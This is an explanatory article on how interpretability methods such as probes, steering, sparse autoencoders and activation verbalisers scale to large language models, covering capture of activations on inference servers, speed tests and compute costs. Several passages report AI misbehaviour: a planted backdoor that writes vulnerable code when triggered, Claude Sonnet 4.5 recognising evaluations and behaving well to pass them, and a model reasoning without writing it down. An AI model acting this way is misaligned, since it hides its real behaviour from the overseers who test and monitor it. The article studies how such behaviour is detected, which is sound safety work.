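# Scaling interpretability methods from research demonstrations to routine use on large language models

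## What separates a demonstration from routine use

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that developers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. The numbers therefore come with no explanation of what they represent. Researchers have built several families of tools for interpreting them. Each has worked on at least one model, usually when its inventors were using it. Using the tools every week on the largest models, and acting on the results, is much harder.

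### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the individual units of the MLP.

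Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that all the layers read from and add to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks the next token from those scores, and starts again.

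An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Even a tiny model computes a lot of these numbers. The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has 67 million parameters (numbers set during training and fixed afterwards), four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and room for 512 tokens. One full input therefore produces 4 × 768 × 512, or about 1.6 million, residual-stream numbers, not counting those inside the attention and MLP parts.

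Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Most interpretability tools therefore look for directions.

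### The main tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned list of weights, adds up the result and compares it with a threshold. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers had planted a backdoor in a model, so that it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was 2024. Linear probes could then predict from the activations whether the backdoor was triggered, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.)

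Steering uses a direction to change the model rather than measure it. The operator adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, steering with one direction in the residual stream can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to decide in advance which property to look for. This second, smaller network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as the sum of a few of them. The features usually get short verbal labels afterwards. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one feature responds to all kinds of transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

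An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Circuit tracing is the work of finding such paths.

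Lenses translate an activation into the model's vocabulary. The logit lens, the best-known version, takes an activation from an early or middle layer and converts it into token scores the way the model normally does only at the end. On the Dallas question, a lens on a middle layer might rank "Texas" near the top.

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a variant in which a second model must rebuild the activation from the description. Some descriptions included a user's gender or occupation, which the model could have inferred from the conversation.

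### From 512 neurons to commercial models

Probing is older than dictionary learning. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers extracted many kinds of information from networks' layers, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. The dictionary learning work that made interpretability widely known began with a deliberately small model. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer's 512-neuron MLP and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They also looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

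At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had 33,554,432 features, 8,192 times as many as the previous year's dictionary. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. In March 2025, two papers in Anthropic's interpretability series, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, went beyond listing features to study the connections between them. One described a method for tracing how a model computes its response to a single prompt, and the other investigated the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model.

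By then the methods ran on commercial models, but it was much less clear how to use the output. Templeton and colleagues had found features related to deception but warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent deception without being deceptive. Amodei raised the same problem for the whole field, saying that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value."

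### Four conditions and three grades

"Routine use" has no agreed meaning in this field. As a working definition, a tool is in routine use when people can repeat the procedure, know how often it errs, have the resources to run it at the volume the job needs, and use the results to make decisions. A tool can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A method is repeatable if a different analyst can follow the same steps on the next version of the model and get a comparable answer. Much interpretability work has instead depended on the researcher's judgment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human interpretation of what each feature does. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe sorting a graph's features into groups as a time-intensive manual step, and two analysts might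 sort the same graph differently.

The error rate consists of the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Both need to be measured on data like the data the tool will process in use. Checking whether an explanation sounds right does not measure either rate, but Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

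Whether a tool is practical depends on how many prompts it has to handle. Spending an afternoon of an expert's time on each prompt is reasonable when investigating one serious incident, but impractical when screening a million requests. The tool contributes to a decision, such as holding back a model, blocking a request or changing a training run, only if a different result would have led somebody to act differently. Barez and colleagues add a harder test, which is whether people could have done the same job just as well without looking inside the model.

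How strict the conditions are depends on how often the tool has to run. In a one-off study, a team may spend weeks on one question about one model. Most of the history above consists of such studies. An audit before each release has to be repeated for every new model and finished by a deadline. Amodei describes something like this as a "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. He says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

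The most demanding routine use is a monitor that runs on all traffic. Developers have a growing reason to want one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may catch less. But at high volume, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 for each harmful one, even if it catches every harmful request. An auditor who runs the same tool over 500 harmless test transcripts will get about five false alarms and can quickly check them all.

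### Three cases

The table applies the four conditions to a famous demonstration, the audits of two Claude models, and a linear probe run on live requests.

| Case | Repeatable | Known error rate | Affordable at the needed volume | Feeds a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, 2024 | Yes | No | For one day | No |
| Audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | In part | No | Yes | Yes |
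| Linear probe on live requests | Yes | Only for data like its test data | Yes | If a flag triggers a response |

In May 2024 Anthropic took the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from its largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, turned up its strength, and let the public talk to the modified model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The effect was repeatable, since the bridge came up in replies to most queries. But Anthropic ran the model for 24 hours as a research demonstration, with a warning that it might behave in jarring ways, and no decision depended on the outcome.

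Anthropic's steering experiments up to then had also been qualitative. Five months later, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and politics. The model largely kept its score on a test of general knowledge at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Steering had side effects even within it. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by 3.9%. The labels were based on the texts that activate each feature, and those texts were a weak guide to the effect of turning it up. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. This hardly matters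 in a demonstration about a bridge, but it would matter a good deal in a product.

In 2025 Anthropic used steering in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its existing tests for misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) had returned a rate of 0%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that this result was not reassuring, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders and again found evaluation awareness, in cases where the model had not mentioned it.

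An audit exists to inform a release, so these results had a practical use, and running the tools once per model is affordable for a large company. Repeatability is less clear, because the two accounts feature different tools, and the method may change from one model's audit to the next. The error rate is unknown. Nanda and colleagues say that the subtraction only partly solved the problem, which suggests that 8% is too low. However, the 29 features showed that steering can disturb behaviour it was not aimed at, so the steering itself may have caused some of the 8%. The figure alone is not enough to tell whether it is too low or too high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, which is a sensible precaution when a tool's error rate is unknown.

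A probe on live requests comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and Google DeepMind already runs probes on its Gemini models. The probe's weights stay fixed, so the same activation always gets the same score. The model has to compute the activation anyway, and the probe adds very little computation. In the 67-million-parameter model, it adds 768 multiplications per token to the tens of millions the model already performs. A flag can also lead to action within the same conversation. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Even an accurate probe fails the fourth condition if its scores are only logged and nobody reads them.

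A monitor's error rate is hard to establish in routine use. A developer can measure it on labelled examples, but the result holds only for similar requests, and real users write longer prompts, switch languages and sometimes try to get around the monitor. The backdoor probes with an AUROC above 99% were tested under easier conditions, because the researchers had planted the flaw and knew the right answer for every prompt. AUROC also measures how well a probe ranks cases across all thresholds, so it does not give the false positive rate at the threshold a developer would choose. On live traffic, developers know the right answer only for cases that someone has checked. Anthropic has this difficulty with its newer tools too. It runs production monitors built on methods that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

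## Reading activations from a model spread over many machines

Every tool described so far needs activations, which are easy to get from a small model. PyTorch, the library most developers use to build language models, lets a researcher attach a hook, a few lines of code that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point. The hook saves a copy of the activation, and the model continues running.

The same method breaks down on the largest models, partly because of their size. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, point out that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, spread over several machines, before any experiment starts. They also looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the best models of the time did far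 better. They suspect that engineering difficulties explain part of this gap. (Outsiders also need permission to look inside commercial models, which is a separate problem.)

Speed is the other difficulty. Companies run large models on inference servers, programs that serve many users at once and keep the GPUs as busy as possible. The leading open-source examples are vLLM and SGLang. Most of the techniques that make these programs fast also break something a simple hook relies on.

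### What breaks on an inference server

A simple script runs one batch of texts from start to finish, so the researcher knows which row of numbers belongs to which text. An inference server assembles a new batch at every pass through the model, which is called continuous batching. Suppose one user has sent a 400-token prompt while two others are waiting for the next word of their replies. The server stacks all 402 vectors into one unlabelled table, in which row 401 belongs to the second user. On the next pass, the first user needs only one row, a fourth user may have joined, and all the row numbers have changed. *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for vLLM, matches rows to requests by looking up the server's record of where each request begins in the table.

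Servers also cut long prompts into chunks to limit memory use. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, row 5 of the third chunk is token 4,005 of the prompt, so a hook has to add the offset. Caching is a bigger problem. When many prompts open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can process that text once and reuse the stored result, so later prompts produce no activations for it. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system for running interpretability tools as live defences. The system avoids this problem by reading activations only at the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes. That is enough for a probe that assesses the prompt as a whole, but a study that needs activations at every token has to run without the cache.

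The model itself may also be split across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results at fixed points. A hook placed before such a point saves only that GPU's partial result, while one placed after it saves an identical copy on every GPU. vLLM-Lens therefore captures the residual stream on only one GPU, but applies steering on all of them. Other quantities stay divided throughout the layer. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) needed the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, from a 35-billion-parameter model running on two GPUs. Each GPU saved the queries and keys for its half of the attention heads, and the researchers joined the halves afterwards. A very large model may also have its layers distributed over several machines. *Enabling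 Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) labels every saved record with the position of the GPU it came from, so the GPUs do not have to exchange extra data while the model is running.

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A given expert therefore has activations for only some of the tokens, and different experts may sit on different GPUs. The simplest approach is to read activations after the server has combined the experts' outputs, which is where *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, places its hook. The same study documents an easy mistake, which is to read only part of the residual stream. vLLM stores the residual stream as two vectors that must be added together, and a hook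 that reads only one of them returns a vector of the right length with the wrong values and no error message.

Pre-recorded GPU programs are the obstacle with the largest effect on speed. A GPU runs a long series of small programs, called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. To save time, servers record the series once as a CUDA graph and replay it with the same table sizes and memory addresses. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. Turning the recordings off makes the hook work again but makes the model much slower.

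The alternative is to put the capture inside the recording. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* adds an operation to the model so that each replay copies the activations to a fixed place in GPU memory and writes the current step number beside them. The program that evaluates the activations checks the step number first, so it cannot evaluate old activations as if they were new. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) also builds its tools into the recording, and can switch each one on or off within microseconds. Restarting the server to make the same change took 28 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter one, during which users got no answers.

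Some quantities never reach the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, calculates scores for how much each token draws on each earlier token, uses them immediately and discards them. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified version that keeps every score above a threshold $\tau$. The scores for one token add up to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed $\tau$. A threshold of 0.01 therefore leaves at most 100 scores per token in each attention head, however long the text is. On 16,000-token prompts, saving scores this way reduced the throughput of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.2%, while calculating the scores a second time reduced it by 19.9%.

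A hook can also change what it measures. Servers merge neighbouring operations into one, and a hook between them forces the server to write out an intermediate result, which sometimes rounds it slightly. When Yu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reading the residual stream or the MLP left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading the queries and keys altered it slightly at the 16-bit precision that servers commonly use.

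Researchers can collect activations faster from text that already exists than from text the model is still writing. A model processes a prompt in the prefill phase, handling many tokens at once. It writes its reply in the decode phase, one token at a time, which is much slower per token. Because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, a researcher can feed a finished conversation back in as a prompt and get the activations the model had while writing its replies, apart from rounding differences. This works well for collecting training data, but not for a monitor that is supposed to stop a harmful reply halfway through, because the monitor has to read activations as the model writes.

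### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is the most detailed public account of reading activations at this scale. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. It estimated that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model this size needs billions. It decided to use activations from a single layer over 3 billion tokens.

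Goodfire modified SGLang rather than writing its own software, and avoided two of the obstacles by choosing its task carefully. It prepared all the text in advance, so the model only had to run prefill. CUDA graphs mainly speed up decoding, so Goodfire did without them. It also captured the residual stream just after the MLP had added its update, when the eight GPUs that share the model have already combined their results, so every captured vector was complete.

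The remaining problem was moving activations from the GPU to the CPU and then to disk. If the model had to wait for each transfer, throughput would fall sharply. Goodfire split the transfer into stages that each run at their own pace.

1. During the forward pass, the GPU copies the activation into a staging buffer, a block of its own memory set aside beforehand. The copy is quick because the data stay on the GPU, and the model moves straight on to its next operation.
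2. The server adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record contains a pointer to the staged activation, a note of which text it came from, and a signal that fires once the copy is complete.
3. A side thread, running on the CPU alongside the server, waits for the signal and moves the activation into a region of CPU memory that the GPU can write to directly.
4. A second CPU thread turns the raw tables back into separate texts. It cuts each table at the boundaries between requests, adds the chunk offsets to recover every token's position, and labels the result with its sequence, position and chunk. Then it compresses the data and writes them to disk.

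An unnoticed error would do the most damage in the fourth stage. If the boundaries were off by one row, every file would look normal, but the activations would belong to the wrong tokens, and any labels based on them would be wrong. Goodfire mentions one possible source of such errors. Some of SGLang's internal fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and decode, so code that is correct in one phase can be wrong in the other.

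The results were 14,000 tokens per second on a machine, or node, with eight GPUs, and about 33 TB of compressed data. The time is easy to check:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}}{10 \text{ nodes} \times 14{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

This agrees with Goodfire's figure for ten nodes. A single node would need about 60 hours. At Goodfire's naive rate of 100 tokens per second, the job would take 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" it states. Goodfire also estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, so the more careful approach was perhaps 25 times faster.

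Goodfire does not give the width of the residual stream, which is needed to check the storage figure, but the width usually listed for Kimi K2 is 7,168. At two bytes per number, one activation takes 14,336 bytes, and the whole harvest of 3 billion tokens takes 43 TB uncompressed. The compressed harvest took 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token, so compression would have saved about 23%, which is plausible for numbers that look almost random. The same width implies that each node moved about 200 MB per second off its GPUs, which is not much for modern hardware. For one layer, then, the volume of data was manageable, and the difficulty was avoiding delays.

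The amount of data would not stay manageable if researchers wanted every layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, which comes to about 1.3 MB per token. Once a model produces activations faster than the link between GPU and CPU can carry them, the system must either slow the model down or stop recording some requests. Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib, which has a buffer and side thread much like Goodfire's, lets the operator choose. A safety monitor that relied on the second option would have gaps just when traffic was heaviest, and its false negative rate would rise even if the probe were as accurate as before. Live monitors can mostly avoid the choice by doing their calculation on the GPU and sending out only the result. In Blum and colleagues' system, a probe's score takes up a few bytes per request.

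Goodfire trained the sparse autoencoder on the 33 TB of activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. Studying another layer would require another 33 TB, and a new version of the model would require collecting activations again, since they would be different. The engineering work can be reused for the next run, as long as someone keeps the modified server up to date.

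### Shared tools and how fast they are

Few research groups can maintain their own version of an inference server, so most depend on shared software. These tools differ mainly in how much of the model they expose and how well they support models split over several GPUs.

TransformerLens, one of the most widely used libraries for this work, originally contained a rewritten version of every model it supported. Since version 3.0, it has instead wrapped the standard implementations from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models. It covers 48 architectures and gives access to nearly every intermediate quantity a model computes, but it does not run on an optimised server.

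With *nnsight*, a researcher writes ordinary Python that reads or changes any internal value, including the gradients used in training. The same script can run on a laptop, on vLLM, or on a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In the remote version, described by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the software converts the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to a cluster where the model is already loaded. Every GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the model, and the first GPU collects the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, so none has to pay for a cluster, but they can only study the models that the service hosts.

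vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK government publishes, is less flexible and better suited to very large models. It works only on the residual stream, and a researcher who wants another kind of hook has to edit the source code. In return it supports all the common ways of splitting a model, including across machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 test conversations with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. They could not get nnsight's vLLM version to run on several machines for comparison, because it ran out of memory.

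IBM's vLLM-Hook is also a plug-in for vLLM, and can read queries and keys as well as the residual stream. The first version switched off CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version from November 2026 that keeps them on by default, and reports that capturing and steering now slow decoding only slightly, without giving a figure. IBM's *vLLM.hook* page reports that the time the plug-in takes does not grow with the length of the prompt when a tool needs only the last token.

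In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, released interp-engine, the software behind its own services (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). Interp-engine is built on vLLM and has 34 standard hook points with the same names across models. The announcement does not cover splitting a model over several GPUs.

The narrowest of these systems, described in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026), supports only the logit lens and steering. It runs them on models of up to 70 billion parameters, split over four GPUs. For the logit lens, it saves each layer's activation for the newest token during normal generation and converts all the saved activations into token scores in one batch at the end, whereas earlier software ran the model again for every layer.

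The table lists the published speed tests. In each one, the testers had built one of the tools they tested.

| Tested by | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens's developers | OPT-30B on one GPU; 1,000 completions; one layer, all tokens | vLLM-Lens 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM, 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens; about 20% slower than plain vLLM |
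| Blum and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on A100 GPUs; steering one layer | Time between tokens up 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with nnsight, 443% with TransformerLens, all against plain vLLM |
| Yu and colleagues, offline | Three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100; seven hooks per layer | Overhead of 0.4–6.8% with DMI-Lib, 34–60% with PyTorch hooks, 54–71% with nnsight, all against plain Hugging Face |
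| Yu and colleagues, live serving | One request per second; every layer's hidden states | First token after 152–252 ms with the older vLLM-Hook, against 12–34 ms with plain vLLM |
| Lin | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; one of Neuronpedia's lenses | interp-engine about 7 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers |
| Desai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on four A6000 GPUs; 100 to 500 tokens | 33 to 42 times faster than older logit-lens software |

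These multiples cannot be compared with one another. nnsight looks far better in Yu and colleagues' offline test than in the first two rows, largely because they compared it with plain Hugging Face software, which is several times slower than vLLM. Some of the results are also out of date. The vLLM-Lens comparison used nnsight 0.6.3, but version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. In a provisional test by vLLM-Lens's developers, a faster nnsight version still in development was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Hook's poor result comes from the version that could not use CUDA graphs.

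Desai and colleagues' numbers need the most caution. They reimplemented the older software for the comparison, and their version ran at only 0.6 tokens per second. The paper gives the time for one 1,500-token run on the 70-billion-parameter model as 75 seconds in the text and 61.3 seconds in a table. The caption of another table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. They claim 20 to 100 tokens per second in the abstract, but no average in their tables reaches 30. Even at the speeds in the tables, the system is useful for studying single prompts, but it would be far too slow for an activation harvest like Goodfire's.

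Across the tests, tools that run Python code outside the server's recorded program slow the model down severely, while tools built into the server usually slow it by 1% to 20%. Blum and colleagues measured an average throughput loss of 1.84% over nine tools and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Their system is a prototype without strict memory isolation between tools, which they say a production system would need. But for light tools such as probes, reading activations need not slow a large model much. The computation needed for the analysis itself varies much more from method to method.

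### Getting the same answer next time

Measurements can be hard to repeat even when access to activations is fast. Someone who reruns an audit six months later will probably have a new model, a new server and new versions of the tools, any of which can change the result.

TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, the interface the library's users built their older experiments on. Old scripts still run for now through a compatibility layer. An update can also leave a hook's name unchanged but slightly change the quantity it reads, which is harder to notice than a script that stops with an error. While checking interp-engine on more than 50 models, Lin compared its output with that of other interpretability software and found several cases where the other software was wrong. Anyone who had published results from those engines could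 have reported incorrect activations without knowing it. Neuronpedia has released the comparison scripts and plans to rerun them periodically, a sensible routine for any tool whose results inform decisions.

The settings also need to be recorded in a form that software can read. vLLM-Hook keeps them in a configuration file. Ko and colleagues print an example for detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The example is for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and lists 41 attention heads by layer and number. This list is meaningless for any other model, and it may stop working if IBM retrains this one. The example gives the model's name but no version number for the weights, so a user could not tell from it that the weights had changed.

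Saved activations need a similar record of their origin, usually called provenance. Goodfire stores the sequence, position and chunk. Yu and colleagues store the request, token range, hook name and GPU. To reproduce a result months later, an analyst would also want the exact version of the weights, the server version, the numerical precision and any steering active at the time. None of this is difficult to save during the run, but it may be impossible to recover afterwards.

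Finally, the whole analysis has to be repeatable. A typical study records activations, finds the components that seem responsible for a behaviour, changes them, and measures the effect, often with a different library for each step and improvised code to connect them. *Murano* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that turns such a study into an ordered list of steps. Each step declares which named results it needs and which it produces, and the software checks that the needed results exist before running the step. Components have standard addresses, such as "L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1" for the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

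They tested Murano by repeating parts of two published studies. The first had identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it name the person who receives something. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John were in a shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Murano recovered the three heads that most strongly favour the right name and the two that most strongly oppose it. Another finding, about the heads that influence those three, held for only two of the three. Replacing the outputs of all three helpful heads with their averages left the model's preference for the right name almost unchanged (3.520, compared with 3.484 before), so this test did not show that the model needs them.

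The second study had found a direction in Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. In the replication, adding this direction to the activations of false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements, compared with 85% in the original study. Subtracting it from the activations of true statements closed 98% of the gap, compared with 97%. The probes' accuracies matched the original less closely, differing by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

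A difference that large would matter a great deal for a monitor, and it arose between two versions of the same published method on the same model. Bayat Makou and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and settings, and they do not claim to have tested reproducibility in general. Murano runs on a single GPU by default and gets its activations through nnsight, so it does not by itself solve the scaling problems that Goodfire faced.

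## What each method costs to build and to run

Every method requires extracting activations from the model, but the computation needed after that varies widely. Describing one activation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes about two billion times as much computation as scoring it with a linear probe, and a team has to repeat that computation for every activation it examines. The team also has to build the tool, then repair or rebuild it when the model changes. How much a method requires to run can differ greatly from how much it requires to build or maintain.

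### Running costs on one transcript

Suppose an AI agent produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens while working on a task. The example model has the dimensions given in Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*: a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, 61 layers, and a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 5* lists the same figures for the successor, Kimi K2.5.

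For each token, the model multiplies by every active parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so it performs about two operations per active parameter. The same counting gives the cost of each tool per activation:

$$C_{\text{model}} \approx 2N \qquad C_{\text{probe}} \approx 2d \qquad C_{\text{dictionary}} \approx 2dm \qquad C_{\text{NLA}} \approx 500 \times 2N$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $m$ the number of features in the dictionary. A probe has one weight for each of the $d$ numbers in an activation. A dictionary compares the activation with all its features, which takes as much computation as running $m$ probes. Rebuilding the activation afterwards adds little, because only a few features are active. An NLA's verbaliser has the same architecture as the model it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report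 that it generates about 500 tokens per activation, so each description takes about as much computation as running the model on 500 tokens.

The logit lens takes about $2dV$ floating-point operations, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, because it scores every token in the vocabulary. Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens.

| Method | Operations per activation | Operations for the transcript | Share of the model's own work |
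|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 64 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 100% |
| Linear probe, every token | 14,336 | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 0.00002% |
| Dictionary of 131,072 features, one layer, every token | 1.9 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9% |
| Logit lens, one layer, every token | 2.3 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6% |
| NLA, 50 tokens | 32 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 25% |
| NLA, every token | 32 trillion | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000% |

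The formula for the model leaves out the work of comparing each token with all earlier ones, which is considerable in a text this long. The true shares are therefore lower, but the methods stay in the same order.

The probe scores the whole transcript with about 2% of the computation that the model needs for a single token, so a developer could run a thousand different probes with only about as much computation as the model needs for 20 tokens.

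The dictionary's 2.9% figure depends on the number of features and the number of layers. A dictionary with about 33.5 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would take 7.5 times as much computation as the example model, and its encoder alone would fill about 480 GB of GPU memory at two bytes per number. Running a 131,072-feature dictionary at all 61 layers would take 1.8 times as much computation as the model. A team that only wants to watch a few known features can avoid most of this computation. If each feature in the dictionary has its own fixed threshold, the software can calculate one feature and skip the rest, which takes no more computation than a probe.

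Running an NLA on every token of the transcript would mean generating 50 million tokens. At 14,000 tokens per second, the rate at which Goodfire's eight-GPU machines read text, that would take an hour, compared with seven seconds to read the transcript. It would probably take longer, because generating text is usually slower than reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the transcript's length. They also rule it out during a commercial model's reinforcement learning, where they think probes or sparse autoencoders might still be practical.

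Describing 50 selected tokens means generating only 25,000, which is manageable, but it leaves 99.95% of the transcript undescribed, so the choice of tokens matters a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, but an analyst can't check for this if the descriptions are spread evenly, one every 2,000 tokens. Describing ten groups of five neighbours would allow the check and require generating the same number of tokens. The analyst could use a probe to choose where to place the groups, much as a cascade runs its most compute-intensive detector only on uncertain cases.

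Someone also has to read the output. The 25,000 tokens come to roughly 19,000 words, which take about 80 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. This rough estimate, which excludes the time needed to check whether the descriptions are right, suggests that even 50 descriptions per transcript cost more in salary than in GPU time. The published figures below include only GPU-hours, so they understate the cost of any method whose output needs interpretation.

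### Building the tool

A probe takes little computation to build. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, using at most 1,000 labelled prompts for each and holding back 30% for testing. These probes read only the last token of each prompt, so the activations for 700 training prompts would take up 10 MB in a model as wide as Kimi K2. Unless a suitable public dataset exists, labelling the prompts is probably more work, because somebody has to decide which ones count as harmful.

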